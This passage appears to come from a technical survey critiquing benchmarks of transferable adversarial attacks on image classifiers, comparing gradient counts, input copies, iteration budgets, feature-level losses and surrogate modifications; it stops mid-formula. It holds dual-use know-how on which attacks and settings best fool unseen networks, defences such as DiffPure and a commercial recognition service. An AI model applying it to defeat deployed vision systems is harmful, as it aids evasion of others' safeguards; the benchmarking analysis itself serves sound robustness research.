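Most of the top attacks in Wang and colleagues' gradient table compute more than one gradient per iteration. Variance tuning, covered earlier, averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA) also corrects the current gradient with an average from sampled neighbours. It makes smaller updates to pixels whose gradient changes sign between consecutive iterations, whereas the ordinary sign rule gives them a full step every time.

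Other attacks look for an image whose neighbours also have a high loss. The reasoning is that the victim's loss surface probably resembles the surrogate's but does not match it exactly. An image at a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may therefore miss the corresponding peak on the victim, whereas an image on a broad plateau is more likely to have a high loss on both networks.

One way to look for a plateau is to penalise steep slopes:

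maximise L(x) − λ · ‖∇L(x)‖

Climbing this directly requires the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss, which has more than 22 billion entries for a 224 × 224 image. Penalizing Gradient Norm (PGN) and an attack with the confusingly similar name GNP (Gradient Norm Penalty) both avoid this by comparing gradients at nearby points. If v is the direction of the gradient and h a small distance, the direction to climb is approximately

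(1 − λ/h) · ∇L(x) + (λ/h) · ∇L(x − h · v)

When λ/h is between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of the gradient at the image and the gradient at a point slightly downhill from it. An attack designed to find flat regions therefore averages nearby gradients, much as variance tuning does.

Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF) starts from the worst point in the neighbourhood. An earlier attack, Reverse Adversarial Perturbation (RAP), gives the idea in its simplest form:

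maximise over x′ the minimum over n of L(f(x′ + n), y), with |n| ≤ εₙ at every pixel

The inner problem looks for the small change n that most lowers the surrogate's loss, and the outer problem then alters the image so that the surrogate is still wrong when n is added. Suppose one candidate image has a loss of 9 but a neighbour with a loss of 1, while another has a loss of 6 and no neighbour below 5. The second image scores higher under this objective, although the first scores higher under the ordinary one. Solving the inner problem requires additional gradients. MEF samples the neighbourhood to approximate the points with the lowest loss, and saves some computation by reusing gradients from the outer problem.

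### How much could cost explain?

Wang and colleagues ran these attacks from ResNet-50 for ten iterations. The averages below cover all 13 networks in their table, including the surrogate and the defences. All but two of the gradient counts come from the attacks' formulas and descriptions. The count of 20 for VMI-FGSM comes from Li and colleagues. EMI-FGSM averages gradients at several look-ahead points, and *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) puts its count at five or more forward passes.

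| Attack | Gradients per iteration | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | 27.7% |
| AI-FGTM | 1 | 36.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 38.3% |
| AdaMSI-FGM | probably 1 | 39.9% |
| NI-FGSM | 1 | 40.0% |
| IE-FGSM | 2 | 43.1% |
| GNP | 2 | 43.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 20 | 52.7% |
| EMI-FGSM | at least 5 | 54.7% |
| GRA | several | 67.9% |
| PGN | at least 2 | 70.6% |
| MEF | several | 77.5% |

The lower part of the ranking closely follows the number of gradients per iteration. The two attacks that use two gradients score almost the same, even though IE-FGSM takes its second gradient further uphill and GNP takes it downhill. Their benefit therefore more likely comes from averaging two gradients than from seeking flatness. VMI-FGSM leads MI-FGSM by about 14 points but uses 20 times as many gradients. When Zhao and colleagues increased the DI attack's input copies from 1 to 20, it gained about 11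 points on one victim, so the extra gradients could plausibly account for VMI-FGSM's whole lead.

The number of gradients explains less of the difference between the strongest attacks. MEF is almost 25 points ahead of VMI-FGSM, which already uses 200 gradients per image. MEF may use more, but Wang and colleagues leave detailed settings to their software, and their paper gives no sample counts for GRA, PGN or MEF. Their table also shows that more gradients don't always bring more success. The Direction Tuning Attack computes gradients at several points per iteration and averages 41.2%, less than the patch-wise attack, which computes one gradient per iteration. Where an attack takes its samples and how large its steps are also matter.

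PGN scores 27 points higher than GNP, a gap that is especially hard to interpret because both methods penalise the size of the gradient and approximate the Hessian by comparing nearby gradients. The penalty alone therefore cannot account for PGN's result. Running both with the same number of sampled points would show whether sampling more points explains the difference.

Accounting for computation also changes the assessment of two weaker attacks. AI-FGTM replaces the sign function with a smoother one and takes its step sizes from Adam, a popular optimiser for training networks. AdaMSI-FGM adapts both momentum and step size. Wang and colleagues point out that these later attacks fail to beat VMI-FGSM, and treat this as evidence of unfair comparisons in earlier papers. But VMI-FGSM needs about 20 times as much computation per iteration, so MI and NI are fairer baselines. AI-FGTM does worse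 than both, while AdaMSI-FGM beats MI by 1.6 points and performs about as well as NI.

Giving MI-FGSM 200 iterations would equalise the budgets, but Zhao and colleagues' curves suggest that most of those iterations would be wasted. A better control is MI-FGSM with the same number of noisy copies as the new attack. Li and colleagues compared variance tuning with a noise-averaging baseline of this kind, and the baseline performed better. The same test for GRA, PGN and MEF would show how much their more elaborate rules add to plain averaging.

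### Targeted attacks need longer runs

Using too few iterations was a bigger problem in research on targeted attacks. Dong and colleagues won the targeted track of a 2017 competition with only 20 or 40 iterations, and later studies typically stopped at 20 or fewer. The poor results of those studies encouraged researchers to train extra classifiers or generators for each target label.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) challenged this approach in *On Success and Simplicity*, published at NeurIPS in 2021. (Zhengyu Zhao later led TransferAttackEval.) The three researchers combined momentum with two input transformations, DI's random resizing and TI's shifts, and found that success kept rising well beyond the usual number of iterations. Most of the improvement came from DI, and momentum or TI alone made little difference. Simple attacks had looked hopeless partly because researchers had stopped them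 early and mostly tried momentum.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports success rates for the same kind of attack at 20, 100 and 300 iterations. They were 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8% on the easiest pair of networks, and 3.1%, 8.6% and 10.9% on a harder pair. In both cases, a comparison at 20 iterations would have shown less than half the success rate reached at 300, though most of the increase came by 100.

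But more iterations do not make every targeted attack transfer well. In Zhao and colleagues' later tests, the success rates of MI and NI always stayed below 3% and still fell with too many iterations, while PI eventually reached 9.4%. Wang and colleagues ran a basic ensemble attack for 300 iterations against four surrogates together. It produced the chosen label on about 99% or more of images for three of the surrogates, but on at most 0.9% for any of the nine networks outside the ensemble.

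The difference may arise because DI resizes the image at random before computing each gradient. Three hundred iterations give the attack 300 different views of the image, so adding iterations has some of the same effect as adding input copies. Momentum without random changes only refines the perturbation against the same surrogate.

Zhao, Liu and Larson also changed the loss. The usual cross-entropy loss depends on the probability p of the target label, which the network computes from raw scores called logits. Writing z for the target's logit, the two gradients are

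cross-entropy: ∂L/∂z = p − 1
logit loss, L = −z: ∂L/∂z = −1

When the surrogate is 99% confident in the target label, the cross-entropy gradient has shrunk to −0.01, while the logit loss gradient is unchanged. Zhao, Liu and Larson conclude that the attack stops improving with cross-entropy but can continue to improve with the logit loss. An earlier loss, Po+Trip, was meant to solve the same problem by making gradients grow over time, but they argue that this made the attack overshoot.

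But the shrinking gradient seems to be an incomplete explanation. MI divides each gradient by its size and then uses only the sign of the sum, so a gradient 100 times smaller produces the same step, at least until rounding errors become significant. The two losses' gradients also differ in direction, because cross-entropy raises the target's score relative to its closest competitors, while the logit loss raises it regardless of the other classes. This could matter when the target's closest competitors are different on the victim model.

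### Targeted results at 300 iterations

Wang and colleagues run all their iterative targeted attacks for 300 iterations, which removes the old problem of stopping too early. They state a single step size, 1.6, so the steps add up to 30 times the limit and leave plenty of room for corrections. Their comparison of attacks that transform the input has a surprising winner:

| Attack | Designed for | Average targeted success |
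|---|---|---|
| L2T | untargeted use | 56.6% |
| Everywhere | targeted use | 41.3% |
| OPS | untargeted use | 37.7% |
| DeCoWA | untargeted use | 23.8% |
| BSR | untargeted use | 23.6% |
| ODI | targeted use | 21.9% |
| STM | untargeted use | 17.6% |
| SU | targeted use | 10.8% |
| IDAA | targeted use | 8.7% |

In Wang and colleagues' table, L2T, which learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each iteration, beats Everywhere on 11 of the 13 networks. On Inception-v3, L2T reaches 79.4% and Everywhere 44.5%. They tie on the other two networks, where both attacks almost always fail. These results contradict the paper's claims that the purpose-built attacks generally outperform the untargeted ones and that Everywhere achieves state-of-the-art results on nearly all models.

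Targeted designs may still be useful. The five untargeted attacks here are the best from Wang and colleagues' untargeted table, whereas the four targeted ones include weak performers. Among attacks that change the loss, the targeted designs do better. Clean Feature Mixup, which mixes in features from other images, averages 37.7%, while the two untargeted attacks in that comparison average 4.3% and 1.6%.

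Everywhere's success also depends heavily on the base attack it is added to. In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues divide the image into 16 blocks and sample nine of them at each iteration. They place each block on an otherwise blank image and attack these nine images together with the whole picture. This is meant to put evidence for the target label in many places, because different networks rely on different regions. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding Everywhere raised average success over their four victims from 21.1% to 36.8% with cross-entropy, from 38.6% to 49.7% with the logit loss and from 60.9% to 69.8% with Clean Feature Mixup. Wang and colleagues do not name the base attack in their description, so 41.3% may not be Everywhere's best possible result in their benchmark.

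Everywhere processes ten images per iteration, while the attack it builds on processes one, so 200 iterations take 2,000 gradient evaluations instead of 200. SU follows a similar idea with only two images, the whole picture and one random crop. Some of Everywhere's 30-point lead over SU in TransferAttack could therefore come from the extra images. L2T leads Everywhere at equal iterations, but the two may use very different amounts of computation, since Wang and colleagues' paper does not report how many copies L2T uses.

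Even running attacks for 300 iterations does not make scores comparable across papers. Zeng and colleagues report 61.9% for the plain logit attack from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 after 200 iterations, while Wang and colleagues report 22.8% after 300. In Wang and colleagues' run, the attack produced the target label on only 57.2% of images on ResNet-50 itself, so much of the failure occurred on the surrogate rather than in transfer. The newer ResNet weights that they recommend could be one cause. Their low scores for the logit attack also cast doubt on a 2021 finding by Zhao, Liu and Larson that it beat TTP, which trains a separate generator for each target label. Wang and colleagues report 29.9% for TTP and 14.8% for the logit attack. The ranking will remain uncertain until someone runs both on the same surrogate weights and checks that the logit attack first succeeds on the surrogate.

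## Input-transformation attacks and the number of copies

L2T, which won the targeted comparison, belongs to a large family of attacks that transform the image before computing each gradient. The attacker leaves the surrogate, the loss and the update rule alone and uses

gₜ = (1/m) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(Tᵢ(xₜ)), y)

where T₁ to Tₘ are versions of one transformation and m is the number of input copies. The gradient passes back through each transformation, so it still applies to the pixels of the untransformed image.

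Four early attacks differ mainly in the choice of T:

- DI enlarges the image by a random amount and pads it with zeros to a fixed size. In the settings of Zhao and colleagues the enlargement is at most 10%, so a photograph 224 pixels wide might grow to 235 pixels and get 11 columns of padding. The attack does this with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise leaves the copy unchanged.
- TI shifts the image, in the same settings by up to two pixels in each direction.
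- SI dims the image by multiplying every pixel value by the same factor. A pixel of 120 becomes 60, 30 or 15 as the factor halves.
- Admix adds a faint picture from another class and keeps the original label. At the usual strength of 0.2, a pixel of 120 that coincides with a pixel of 200 in the other picture becomes 160.

Wang and colleagues call the first three DIM, TIM and SIM. They run all four on top of MI-FGSM, while Zhao and colleagues run them on top of PGD, without momentum.

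### Why averaging over copies helps

The surrogate's gradient at a pixel is the sum of a part that other networks would share and a part that depends on incidental details, such as exactly where an edge falls on the network's grid. The incidental part changes from copy to copy, so averaging shrinks it. Suppose the shared part is +1 and the incidental part is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3. If the incidental parts are independent across copies, the averaged gradient has the right sign about 63% of the time with one copy, 77% with five and 93% with twenty. The first four extra copies add about 3.5 percentage points each, and the next fifteen add about one each.

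Real copies are not independent, because they all go through the same surrogate. A quirk of the surrogate that survives every resizing also survives the averaging, however many copies the attacker uses. So the kind of transformation matters as well as the number of copies. As the number of copies grows, each attack approaches the average gradient for its own transformation, and some of these averages probably transfer better than others.

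### Two attacks called TI

The shortcut version of TI blurs one gradient instead of averaging over shifted copies. The two would give the same answer if the surrogate's gradient were the same array of numbers wherever the image moved. Moving each gradient back by its shift and averaging would then come to

Σ wᵢ · S₋ᵢ(∇L(x)) = W ∗ ∇L(x)

where S₋ᵢ undoes shift i, wᵢ is the weight given to that shift, W is the grid of weights (the kernel) and ∗ is convolution. If three neighbouring pixels have gradients of 5, −1 and 5 and equal weights, the blurred value in the middle is 3. The attack then raises the middle pixel, which the original gradient would have lowered, so neighbouring pixels tend to move together.

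This shortcut makes the strange assumption that the gradient stays in place when the image moves. Only then does averaging over shifts blur the gradient. If the surrogate were perfectly invariant to shifts, its gradient would move with the image, so moving it back would return the original gradient and averaging would change nothing. Real networks presumably lie somewhere in between, so it is safer to treat random shifting and smoothing as two attacks.

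The range of shifts also differs. Zhao and colleagues shift the image by at most two pixels. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Liu and Wang, 2025) lists a Gaussian kernel 15 pixels wide for TIM, which mixes in gradients from up to seven pixels away.

The two versions also give very different results. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, random shifting raised the average success rate on Zhao and colleagues' four undefended victims from 54.3% for PGD to 72.6%. Against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the rate rose only from 13.1% to 16.1%. The smoothing version, which Wang and colleagues used, lowered the average on their seven undefended victims from 34.3% for MI-FGSM to 31.1% but raised success against DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%. The five copies in the first experiment may explain why shifting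 did better on undefended networks, but not why smoothing did so much better against DiffPure. Zhao and colleagues argue that DiffPure is bad at removing smooth, coarse patterns, which are what smoothing the gradient produces.

### The same attack with one copy and with twenty

Zhao and colleagues point out that the papers introducing SI, VT (the noise-adding attack) and Admix used several copies for the new attack and compared it with DI or TI at one copy. They show the effect with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim:

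| Attack | Copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 65.38% |
| VT | 20 | 68.62% |
| DI | 20 | 76.46% |

The first two rows put VT 3.24 points ahead. The third row makes it possible to split that lead in two:

68.62 − 65.38 = (68.62 − 76.46) + (76.46 − 65.38)
3.24 = −7.84 + 11.08

When both attacks use 20 copies, VT, which adds noise, is 7.84 points worse than DI, which resizes the image. Increasing DI from 1 copy to 20 improves it by 11.08 points, which is more than 20-copy VT's lead over single-copy DI. Zhao and colleagues tested all five attacks at 1, 5 and 20 copies, and DI and TI outperformed the others each time.

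VT with 20 copies has a similar small lead over DI with one copy in other experiments. Wang and colleagues report averages of 52.7% for VT and 49.6% for DI, and Liu and Wang report 44.4% and 40.6%. A reader of either table would reasonably conclude that noise works slightly better than resizing.

Giving every attack the same number of copies can change what an attack does. Zhao and colleagues describe SI as scaling pixels by 1/2ⁱ. With twenty copies, starting from the full image, the ninth would have no pixel value above 1 out of 255, and the last eleven would be almost perfectly black. Their settings instead list a range of factors from 0.1 to 1, which avoids this problem but differs slightly from the original attack. Admix changes more. Liu and Wang give its standard form as three mixed images at five brightness levels each, or 15 copies. Zhao and colleagues test only the mixing, so their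 result applies only to that part, and the full attack could do better.

### Five copies each

For their main results, Zhao and colleagues ran all five attacks on a ResNet-50 surrogate with five copies and 50 iterations, or 250 gradient evaluations per image. The last column below shows their measure of input diversity.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Average | DiffPure | Input diversity |
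|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% | 76.2% | 16.1% | 0.23 |
| VT | 95.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% | 72.7% | 19.1% | 0.000091 |
| TI | 96.9% | 96.1% | 63.0% | 34.5% | 72.6% | 16.1% | 0.0017 |
| SI | 93.8% | 85.6% | 61.8% | 29.5% | 67.7% | 14.6% | 0.00039 |
| Admix | 86.7% | 83.5% | 53.4% | 26.5% | 62.5% | 14.1% | −0.035 |

Their best-known claim is that DI, the earliest of the five, outperforms all its successors. This is true on all four undefended victims. In the later version of their paper, they also write that DI and TI "always perform the best", which is true of their curves with Inception-v3 as the surrogate but not of this table. VT beats TI by 4.1 points on Inception-v3 and 1.4 on ViT. With 5,000 images, the first gap is too large to be chance, but the second might be due to chance. In the 2022 version, they claimed more carefully that DI was best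 in every case and TI often came second.

When the perturbation limit is halved from 16 to 8, DI's average lead over VT grows from 3.5 points to 10.7, and TI overtakes VT on all four victims. One reason is that DI's scores on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 were already close to the maximum at 16, which limited its lead. Another could be that VT's noise range is proportional to the limit, so it is halved too, while DI's resizing stays the same. The comparison at 8 therefore uses the same number of copies and the same limit for both attacks, but gives VT a weaker transformation than at 16.

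The claim is less secure against defences. VT beats DI by three points against DiffPure, perhaps because VT searches for perturbations that survive added noise, and DiffPure begins by adding noise. MI-FGSM does better than either, at 21.4%, with only ten gradient evaluations. DI leads again against PubDef, at 85.5%, followed by VT at 79.1%. On Google's commercial image-recognition service the order is almost reversed, with Admix at 67%, SI at 66% and DI at 65%. But Zhao and colleagues tested only 100 images per attack there, so the standard error is nearly five points and the order is very weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

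### Does input diversity explain the ranking?

Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's success to the diversity of its copies. They measured how much each transformation changed the network's raw score for its top label, averaged over 5,000 images and ten runs. DI changed the score most and had the highest success rate, while Admix ranked lowest on both measures.

The middle of the ranking doesn't fit the explanation. VT's value is less than a quarter of SI's, yet VT beats SI on all four undefended victims, by 1.6 to 6.9 points. TI's value is about 19 times VT's, but their average success rates are practically the same. The ranking covers five attacks and only the first and last are in the right place, so it supports the explanation only weakly.

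The measure may be flawed. Zhao and colleagues read Admix's negative value as a fall in the score, so the values must be signed changes, which can cancel out. A transformation that raised the score by 2 on half the images and lowered it by 2 on the other half would have a diversity of zero. Ignoring sign, Admix's change is the second largest of the five, about 20 times TI's. SI's value also seems too small, since dimming a typical photograph to as little as a tenth of its brightness surely changes its score by more than 0.0004.

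They treat Admix's negative value as a sign that mixing does not preserve the label well, which is a different problem from low diversity. A transformation could produce very diverse copies and still fail because the object is no longer recognisable in them. It would help to measure diversity and label preservation separately.

A more direct test would compare the gradients of the copies. If two copies have nearly the same gradient, averaging their gradients achieves almost nothing, however different the copies look or score. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) lists the diversity of the images as one of several proposed explanations, along with preserving the image's meaning, changes in the network's attention and the way an attack combines transformations. It proposes looking at how the front end of the surrogate represents the transformed copies,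 and treating them as something like an ensemble of networks.

### DIM, DEM and the newer attacks

TransferAttack contains a similar comparison, though Wang and colleagues did not design it to test the number of copies. DIM, which uses one resized image per iteration, averages 49.6% over their 13 networks. DEM, which averages gradients over several resized images, reaches 68.1%. The gain is largest on Inception-v3, from 57.1% to 91.0%. Some of the gain probably comes from DEM's use of several different resizing factors, since going from one copy to 20 improved DI by only 11 points in the earlier example. Running DIM with DEM's number of copies but DIM's own narrow resizing range would separate the two effects.

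DEM is a much harder baseline to beat. Of the fifteen attacks that come after it in Wang and colleagues' table, seven score lower, including Admix at 56.6%, and an eighth, AITL, ties with it. Five of these eight beat DIM, so they would look like progress if DIM were the only baseline. The other three (ATTA, LPM and MaskBlock) score below both baselines.

The attacks above DEM mostly use more elaborate transformations:

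- BSR cuts the image into blocks, shuffles them and rotates each by a small random angle. It averages 74.0%.
- DeCoWA warps the image elastically, within limits that keep the object recognisable, and averages 74.4%.
- L2T, with its learned combinations of transformations, averages 76.4%.
- OPS combines random transformations with random perturbations of the image and averages 91.2%.

OPS is far ahead of the other attacks. It fools ViT on 90.6% of images, compared with 63.2% for L2T, the next best. It also succeeds against the DiffPure defense on 88.9% of images, while no other attack in the table reaches 50%.

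The size of BSR's lead depends heavily on the baseline. BSR beats DIM by 24.4 points but DEM by only 5.9. On Inception-v3, BSR and DEM are nearly equal, at 90.8% and 91.0%. BSR is still clearly better than DEM on transformers such as PiT, at 79.9% against 63.5%.

### Success beside cost

Wang and colleagues do not report the number of copies, which is set in their software, but Liu and Wang list it for several of the same attacks. Both teams use ResNet-50, ten iterations and a perturbation limit of 16. They also share two researchers and a code library, so the copy counts are probably the same in both sets of results.

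The compute required by L2T and OPS is harder to determine. L2T, introduced in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), draws L transformations per iteration, each a chain of K operations. Each chain needs only one backward pass through the surrogate, so L2T needs at least L gradients per iteration, plus the computation to update its learned probabilities. For OPS, *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) gives pseudocode for a variant with a different step rule. This variant pairs each of Nₑ random perturbations with Nₚ transformations and adds one plain gradient, for a total of Nₑ × Nₚ + 1 gradients per iteration. If Nₑ and Nₚ were both 10, an arbitrary choice, it would need 101 gradients per iteration, or 1,010 per image over 10 iterations.

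The table also includes two more block-based attacks, SIA and SID, as well as Liu and Wang's own method, LI-Boost. LI-Boost shifts the perturbation by up to six pixels while the photograph stays in place, whereas TI moves both together. It averages the gradients from 30 such shifts.

| Attack | Gradients per iteration | Gradients per image | Average, Wang's 13 networks | Average, Liu's 18 networks |
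|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 10 | 38.3% | 28.5% |
| TIM (smoothing) | 1 | 10 | 38.8% | – |
| DIM | 1 | 10 | 49.6% | 40.6% |
| Admix | 15 | 150 | 56.6% | 46.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 210 | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| SIA | 20 | 200 | 71.1% | 61.3% |
| BSR | 20 | 200 | 74.0% | 67.2% |
| SID | 20 | 200 | – | 75.0% |
| LI-Boost with MI-FGSM | 30 | 300 | – | 37.9% |
| DEM | several | unknown | 68.1% | – |
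| DeCoWA | unknown | unknown | 74.4% | – |
| L2T | at least L | at least 10 × L | 76.4% | – |
| OPS | Nₑ × Nₚ + 1 | 10 × (Nₑ × Nₚ + 1) | 91.2% | – |

VMI-FGSM computes one gradient at the image itself and 20 at noisy copies in each iteration, so it uses 210 per image, while SIA, BSR and SID use 200. That is close enough for a reasonably fair comparison, and the four differ by more than 30 points. The number of gradients can't explain that gap, so shuffling and rotating blocks seems to be a better use of 20 copies than adding noise. The table lacks DIM with 20 copies, so readers can't tell how far BSR or SID improves on the oldest attack in the family with the same number of gradients.

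LI-Boost uses gradients inefficiently when added to MI-FGSM. It needs 30 times as many as DIM but scores lower on all eight undefended victims. It raises the average of stronger attacks, for example from 75.0% to 83.2% for SID. But if each of the 30 shifts needs all 20 of SID's copies, the combined attack uses 6,000 gradients per image, compared with 200 for SID alone. LI-Boost also raises DIM from 40.6% to 50.4%, but the combined attack presumably resizes the image 30 times per iteration instead of once, and DEM's results suggest that the resizing alone could produce a gain of that size.

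The value of extra copies also depends on the surrogate. With Swin, a vision transformer, DIM averages 71.2% over Liu and Wang's eight undefended victims and Admix averages 49.3%, although Admix uses 15 times as many gradients. With FasterNet, a convolutional network, Admix averages 75.2% and DIM 40.7%. Plain MI-FGSM averages 41.4% with FasterNet, slightly more than DIM, and the two score nearly the same on most victims, as if DIM's resizing had no effect. That may be a fault in the experiment rather than a property of the network.

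### What should be equal?

Matching the number of copies is equivalent to matching the number of backward passes when attacks run for the same number of iterations and need one gradient per copy. The smoothing version of TI is an exception because one backward pass replaces those for a whole grid of shifted copies. L2T may be another if updating its probabilities needs extra gradients. In such cases, backward passes are the better unit because the number of copies is only a proxy for computation.

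Running time is closer to what an attacker cares about, but it depends on hardware and code. Liu and Wang's measurements suggest that it often makes little difference whether a comparison matches running time or the number of gradients. In their test, nine gradients per iteration took 0.69 seconds per image, 49 took 3.78 seconds and 169 took 13.07 seconds. Time therefore rose almost in proportion to the number of gradients, at about 0.077 seconds for each gradient per iteration. The two measures could diverge for attacks with slow transformations. STM runs each image through a style-transfer network, and AITL trains a network to choose its transformations. A count of backward passes through the surrogate leaves out both of these steps.

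Memory matters because an attacker can process copies together but must run iterations one after another. On a large graphics card with spare capacity, ten iterations with 20 copies might finish much sooner than 200 iterations with one copy, although both use 200 gradients. On a small card, the copies might not fit in memory, and this advantage would disappear. Reporting the largest batch as well as the number of gradients would cover both situations.

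Matching compute does not make a comparison fair if the baseline uses that compute badly. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) is one of the few recent papers with a test at comparable compute. It compares a new method, BMAT, with PGD run for 40 iterations. PGD got worse with the extra iterations, while BMAT gained 41.45% with similar compute. The paper also gives running times, which rose from 1.96 to 2.91 seconds as the average gain over ten victim models rose from 21.2% to 35.27%. This is better practice than reporting success alone. But plain PGD has no random transformation, so extra iterations give it no new views of the image. PGD would be a much stronger baseline if it used the same compute on resized copies.

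There is also a case for ignoring compute. By Liu and Wang's timings, 1,000 gradients on ResNet-50 take about eight seconds per image, which is negligible for an attacker who needs one good image. A defender should therefore worry about OPS whether or not it is efficient. Compute does matter when judging whether the new transformation itself explains the improvement. For OPS, a useful experiment would give DIM the same number of gradients, all computed on resized copies, and measure how much of the 41.6-point gap remains.

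## Attacks that change the loss, the surrogate or train a generator

The attacks covered so far mostly use an ordinary trained network with its usual loss, so counting backward passes measures most of their compute. The attacks in this section can also need a retrained surrogate, a trained generator or several networks at once, and a results table that lists only iterations would omit these requirements.

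### Losses based on features

A classifier processes an image in layers, and each layer outputs a large array of numbers called features. Early layers respond mostly to colours and textures, and later ones to parts of objects. A feature-disruption attack picks one layer, l, and uses a loss that measures the damage there:

maximise d( f_l(x′), f_l(x) )

Here f_l(x) is the output of layer l for image x, and d measures how far apart two outputs are. Networks that differ in their final layers may still compute similar features in their middle layers, so damage to those features should transfer better.

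The simplest d is the squared difference, which counts all features equally, even those that have little influence on the label. Three better-known attacks are more selective about which features they count.

The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA, 2019) starts with an adversarial image from another attack. If u is the change in features that this image caused, ILA looks for a new image whose change v maximizes the dot product u · v. For example, if u is (3, 1), a change of (4, 0) scores 12, while the larger change (0, 6) scores only 6. ILA therefore increases the change in features roughly in the direction that the first attack found.

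FIA (Feature Importance-aware Attack) estimates how much each feature contributes to the true label:

Δ = (1/N) · Σ ∇z_y(x ⊙ Mₙ), with the gradient taken at layer l
minimise Σ Δ · f_l(x′)

z_y is the network's score for the true label, and each mask Mₙ blanks out a random 30% or so of the image. With positive weights in Δ, the attack lowers the feature, and with negative weights it raises it. Features with weights near zero hardly count. NAA (Neuron Attribution-based Attack) estimates importance from gradients along a path towards the image instead of from masked copies. Zhao and colleagues set N to 30 for both.

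The iteration count leaves out these thirty gradients, which FIA computes once per image. Wu and colleagues point out in *一种基于迭代累积梯度的多层特征重要性攻击方法*, a Chinese paper on a multi-layer version of FIA, that they slow FIA down. A 50-iteration run takes about 80 gradients and a 10-iteration run about 40, so the relative overhead is much larger for the shorter run. However, each FIA iteration runs the network only as far as layer l, so it takes less computation than an ordinary iteration. For ILA, the iteration count leaves out the attack that produced the starting image.

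The choice of layer has a large effect on how well the attack transfers. After its first layer, ResNet-50 has four groups of layers, called conv2_x to conv5_x. Zhao and colleagues found that conv3_x always gave the best transfer and that conv5_x did much worse than the earlier groups. They suggest that the last group is too specific to one model, while the earliest features capture only low-level properties. The torchvision library calls conv3_x "layer2", so someone who chose "layer3" to match the number would attack conv4_x by mistake.

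An attacker can't try every layer on the victim to see which works best. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, the paper that introduced ILA, gives a way to choose the layer without any knowledge of the victim. Choosing layers by their success on a benchmark's own victims gives the attacker information that a real one would lack.

With conv3_x and 50 iterations, FIA averaged 86.2% on Zhao and colleagues' four undefended victims, NAA 83.0%, ILA 74.4% and plain PGD 54.3%. AA, which moves the image's features towards those of a picture from another class, averaged only 48.9%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to AA's lack of cross-entropy, but FIA's iterations don't use cross-entropy either. FIA gets information about the label from its feature weights, so AA's problem may be that it has no information about the label.

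### Why FIA and NAA do badly in TransferAttack

Wang and colleagues report averages of only 40.5% for NAA and 38.6% for FIA, hardly better than the 38.3% for MI-FGSM, the backbone attack they build on. (FIA's thirteen printed scores actually average 41.0%, which would put it slightly ahead of NAA.) The two benchmarks share Inception-v3 and a vision transformer as victims, which makes the drop easier to examine:

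| Attack | Inception-v3, TransferAttackEval | Inception-v3, TransferAttack | ViT, TransferAttackEval | ViT, TransferAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 55.8% | 37.4% | 31.4% | 14.5% |
| ILA | 72.3% | 33.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| FIA | 88.4% | 40.2% | 61.8% | 12.6% |
| NAA | 85.0% | 38.2% | 55.0% | 19.5% |
| RPA | – | 76.3% | – | 35.9% |
| BFA | – | 84.8% | – | 52.7% |

MI-FGSM runs for ten iterations in both benchmarks, but its success rate on Inception-v3 is about 18 points lower in TransferAttack. Different images and network weights could explain a drop of that size. FIA's success rate drops by 48 points, so something else must have affected it.

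The number of iterations could explain the discrepancy, since Zhao and colleagues ran the feature attacks for 50 iterations and Wang and colleagues ran them for ten. But RPA and BFA also had ten iterations on the same surrogate and did well. RPA is FIA with patches masked out instead of scattered pixels, and it scored 36 points higher than FIA on Inception-v3. Ten iterations are evidently enough for some feature attacks, but they may still be too few for FIA and NAA. NAA fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on only 84.7% of images, which suggests that the attack had not converged.

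I suspect the cause is the layer or some other detail of the code. Wang and colleagues' paper doesn't show whether FIA and RPA attack the same layer. Different surrogate weights could also change which layer works best. Running FIA from both code libraries at conv3_x, for 10 and 50 iterations, on the old and new ResNet-50 weights would take eight runs and probably settle the question.

Until someone does this, the gains of newer feature attacks over FIA in TransferAttack are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues write that refining the feature weights "consistently outperforms the baseline FIA", which is true in their table, but their FIA barely improves on using no feature loss. BFA's 84.8% on Inception-v3 is below the 88.4% that FIA reached in TransferAttackEval, though the two figures come from different setups.

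### Modifying the surrogate

Attackers can also keep the usual loss and change the network that supplies the gradients. Some changes affect only the backward pass and add almost no computation, while others require training a new network.

SGM (Skip Gradient Method) exploits the structure of ResNets, in which each block adds something to its input instead of replacing it:

z_{i+1} = z_i + F_i(z_i)

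The gradient through a block therefore has two parts, one from the skip connection and one from F. SGM multiplies the part from F by γ, which Zhao and colleagues set to 0.5. With this setting, a gradient path that goes through F in three blocks keeps an eighth of its weight, while a path that uses only skip connections keeps all of it.

LinBP (linear backpropagation) changes how gradients pass through ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero. ReLU's ordinary gradient is zero wherever its input was negative, so those parts of the network contribute nothing to the attacker's gradient. LinBP treats ReLU as linear during the backward pass, which lets gradients through there too. The attacker must choose the layer where this change starts, and Zhao and colleagues start it in the third group of blocks.

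IAA (Intrinsic Adversarial Attack) replaces ReLU with a smooth curve called Softplus:

Softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

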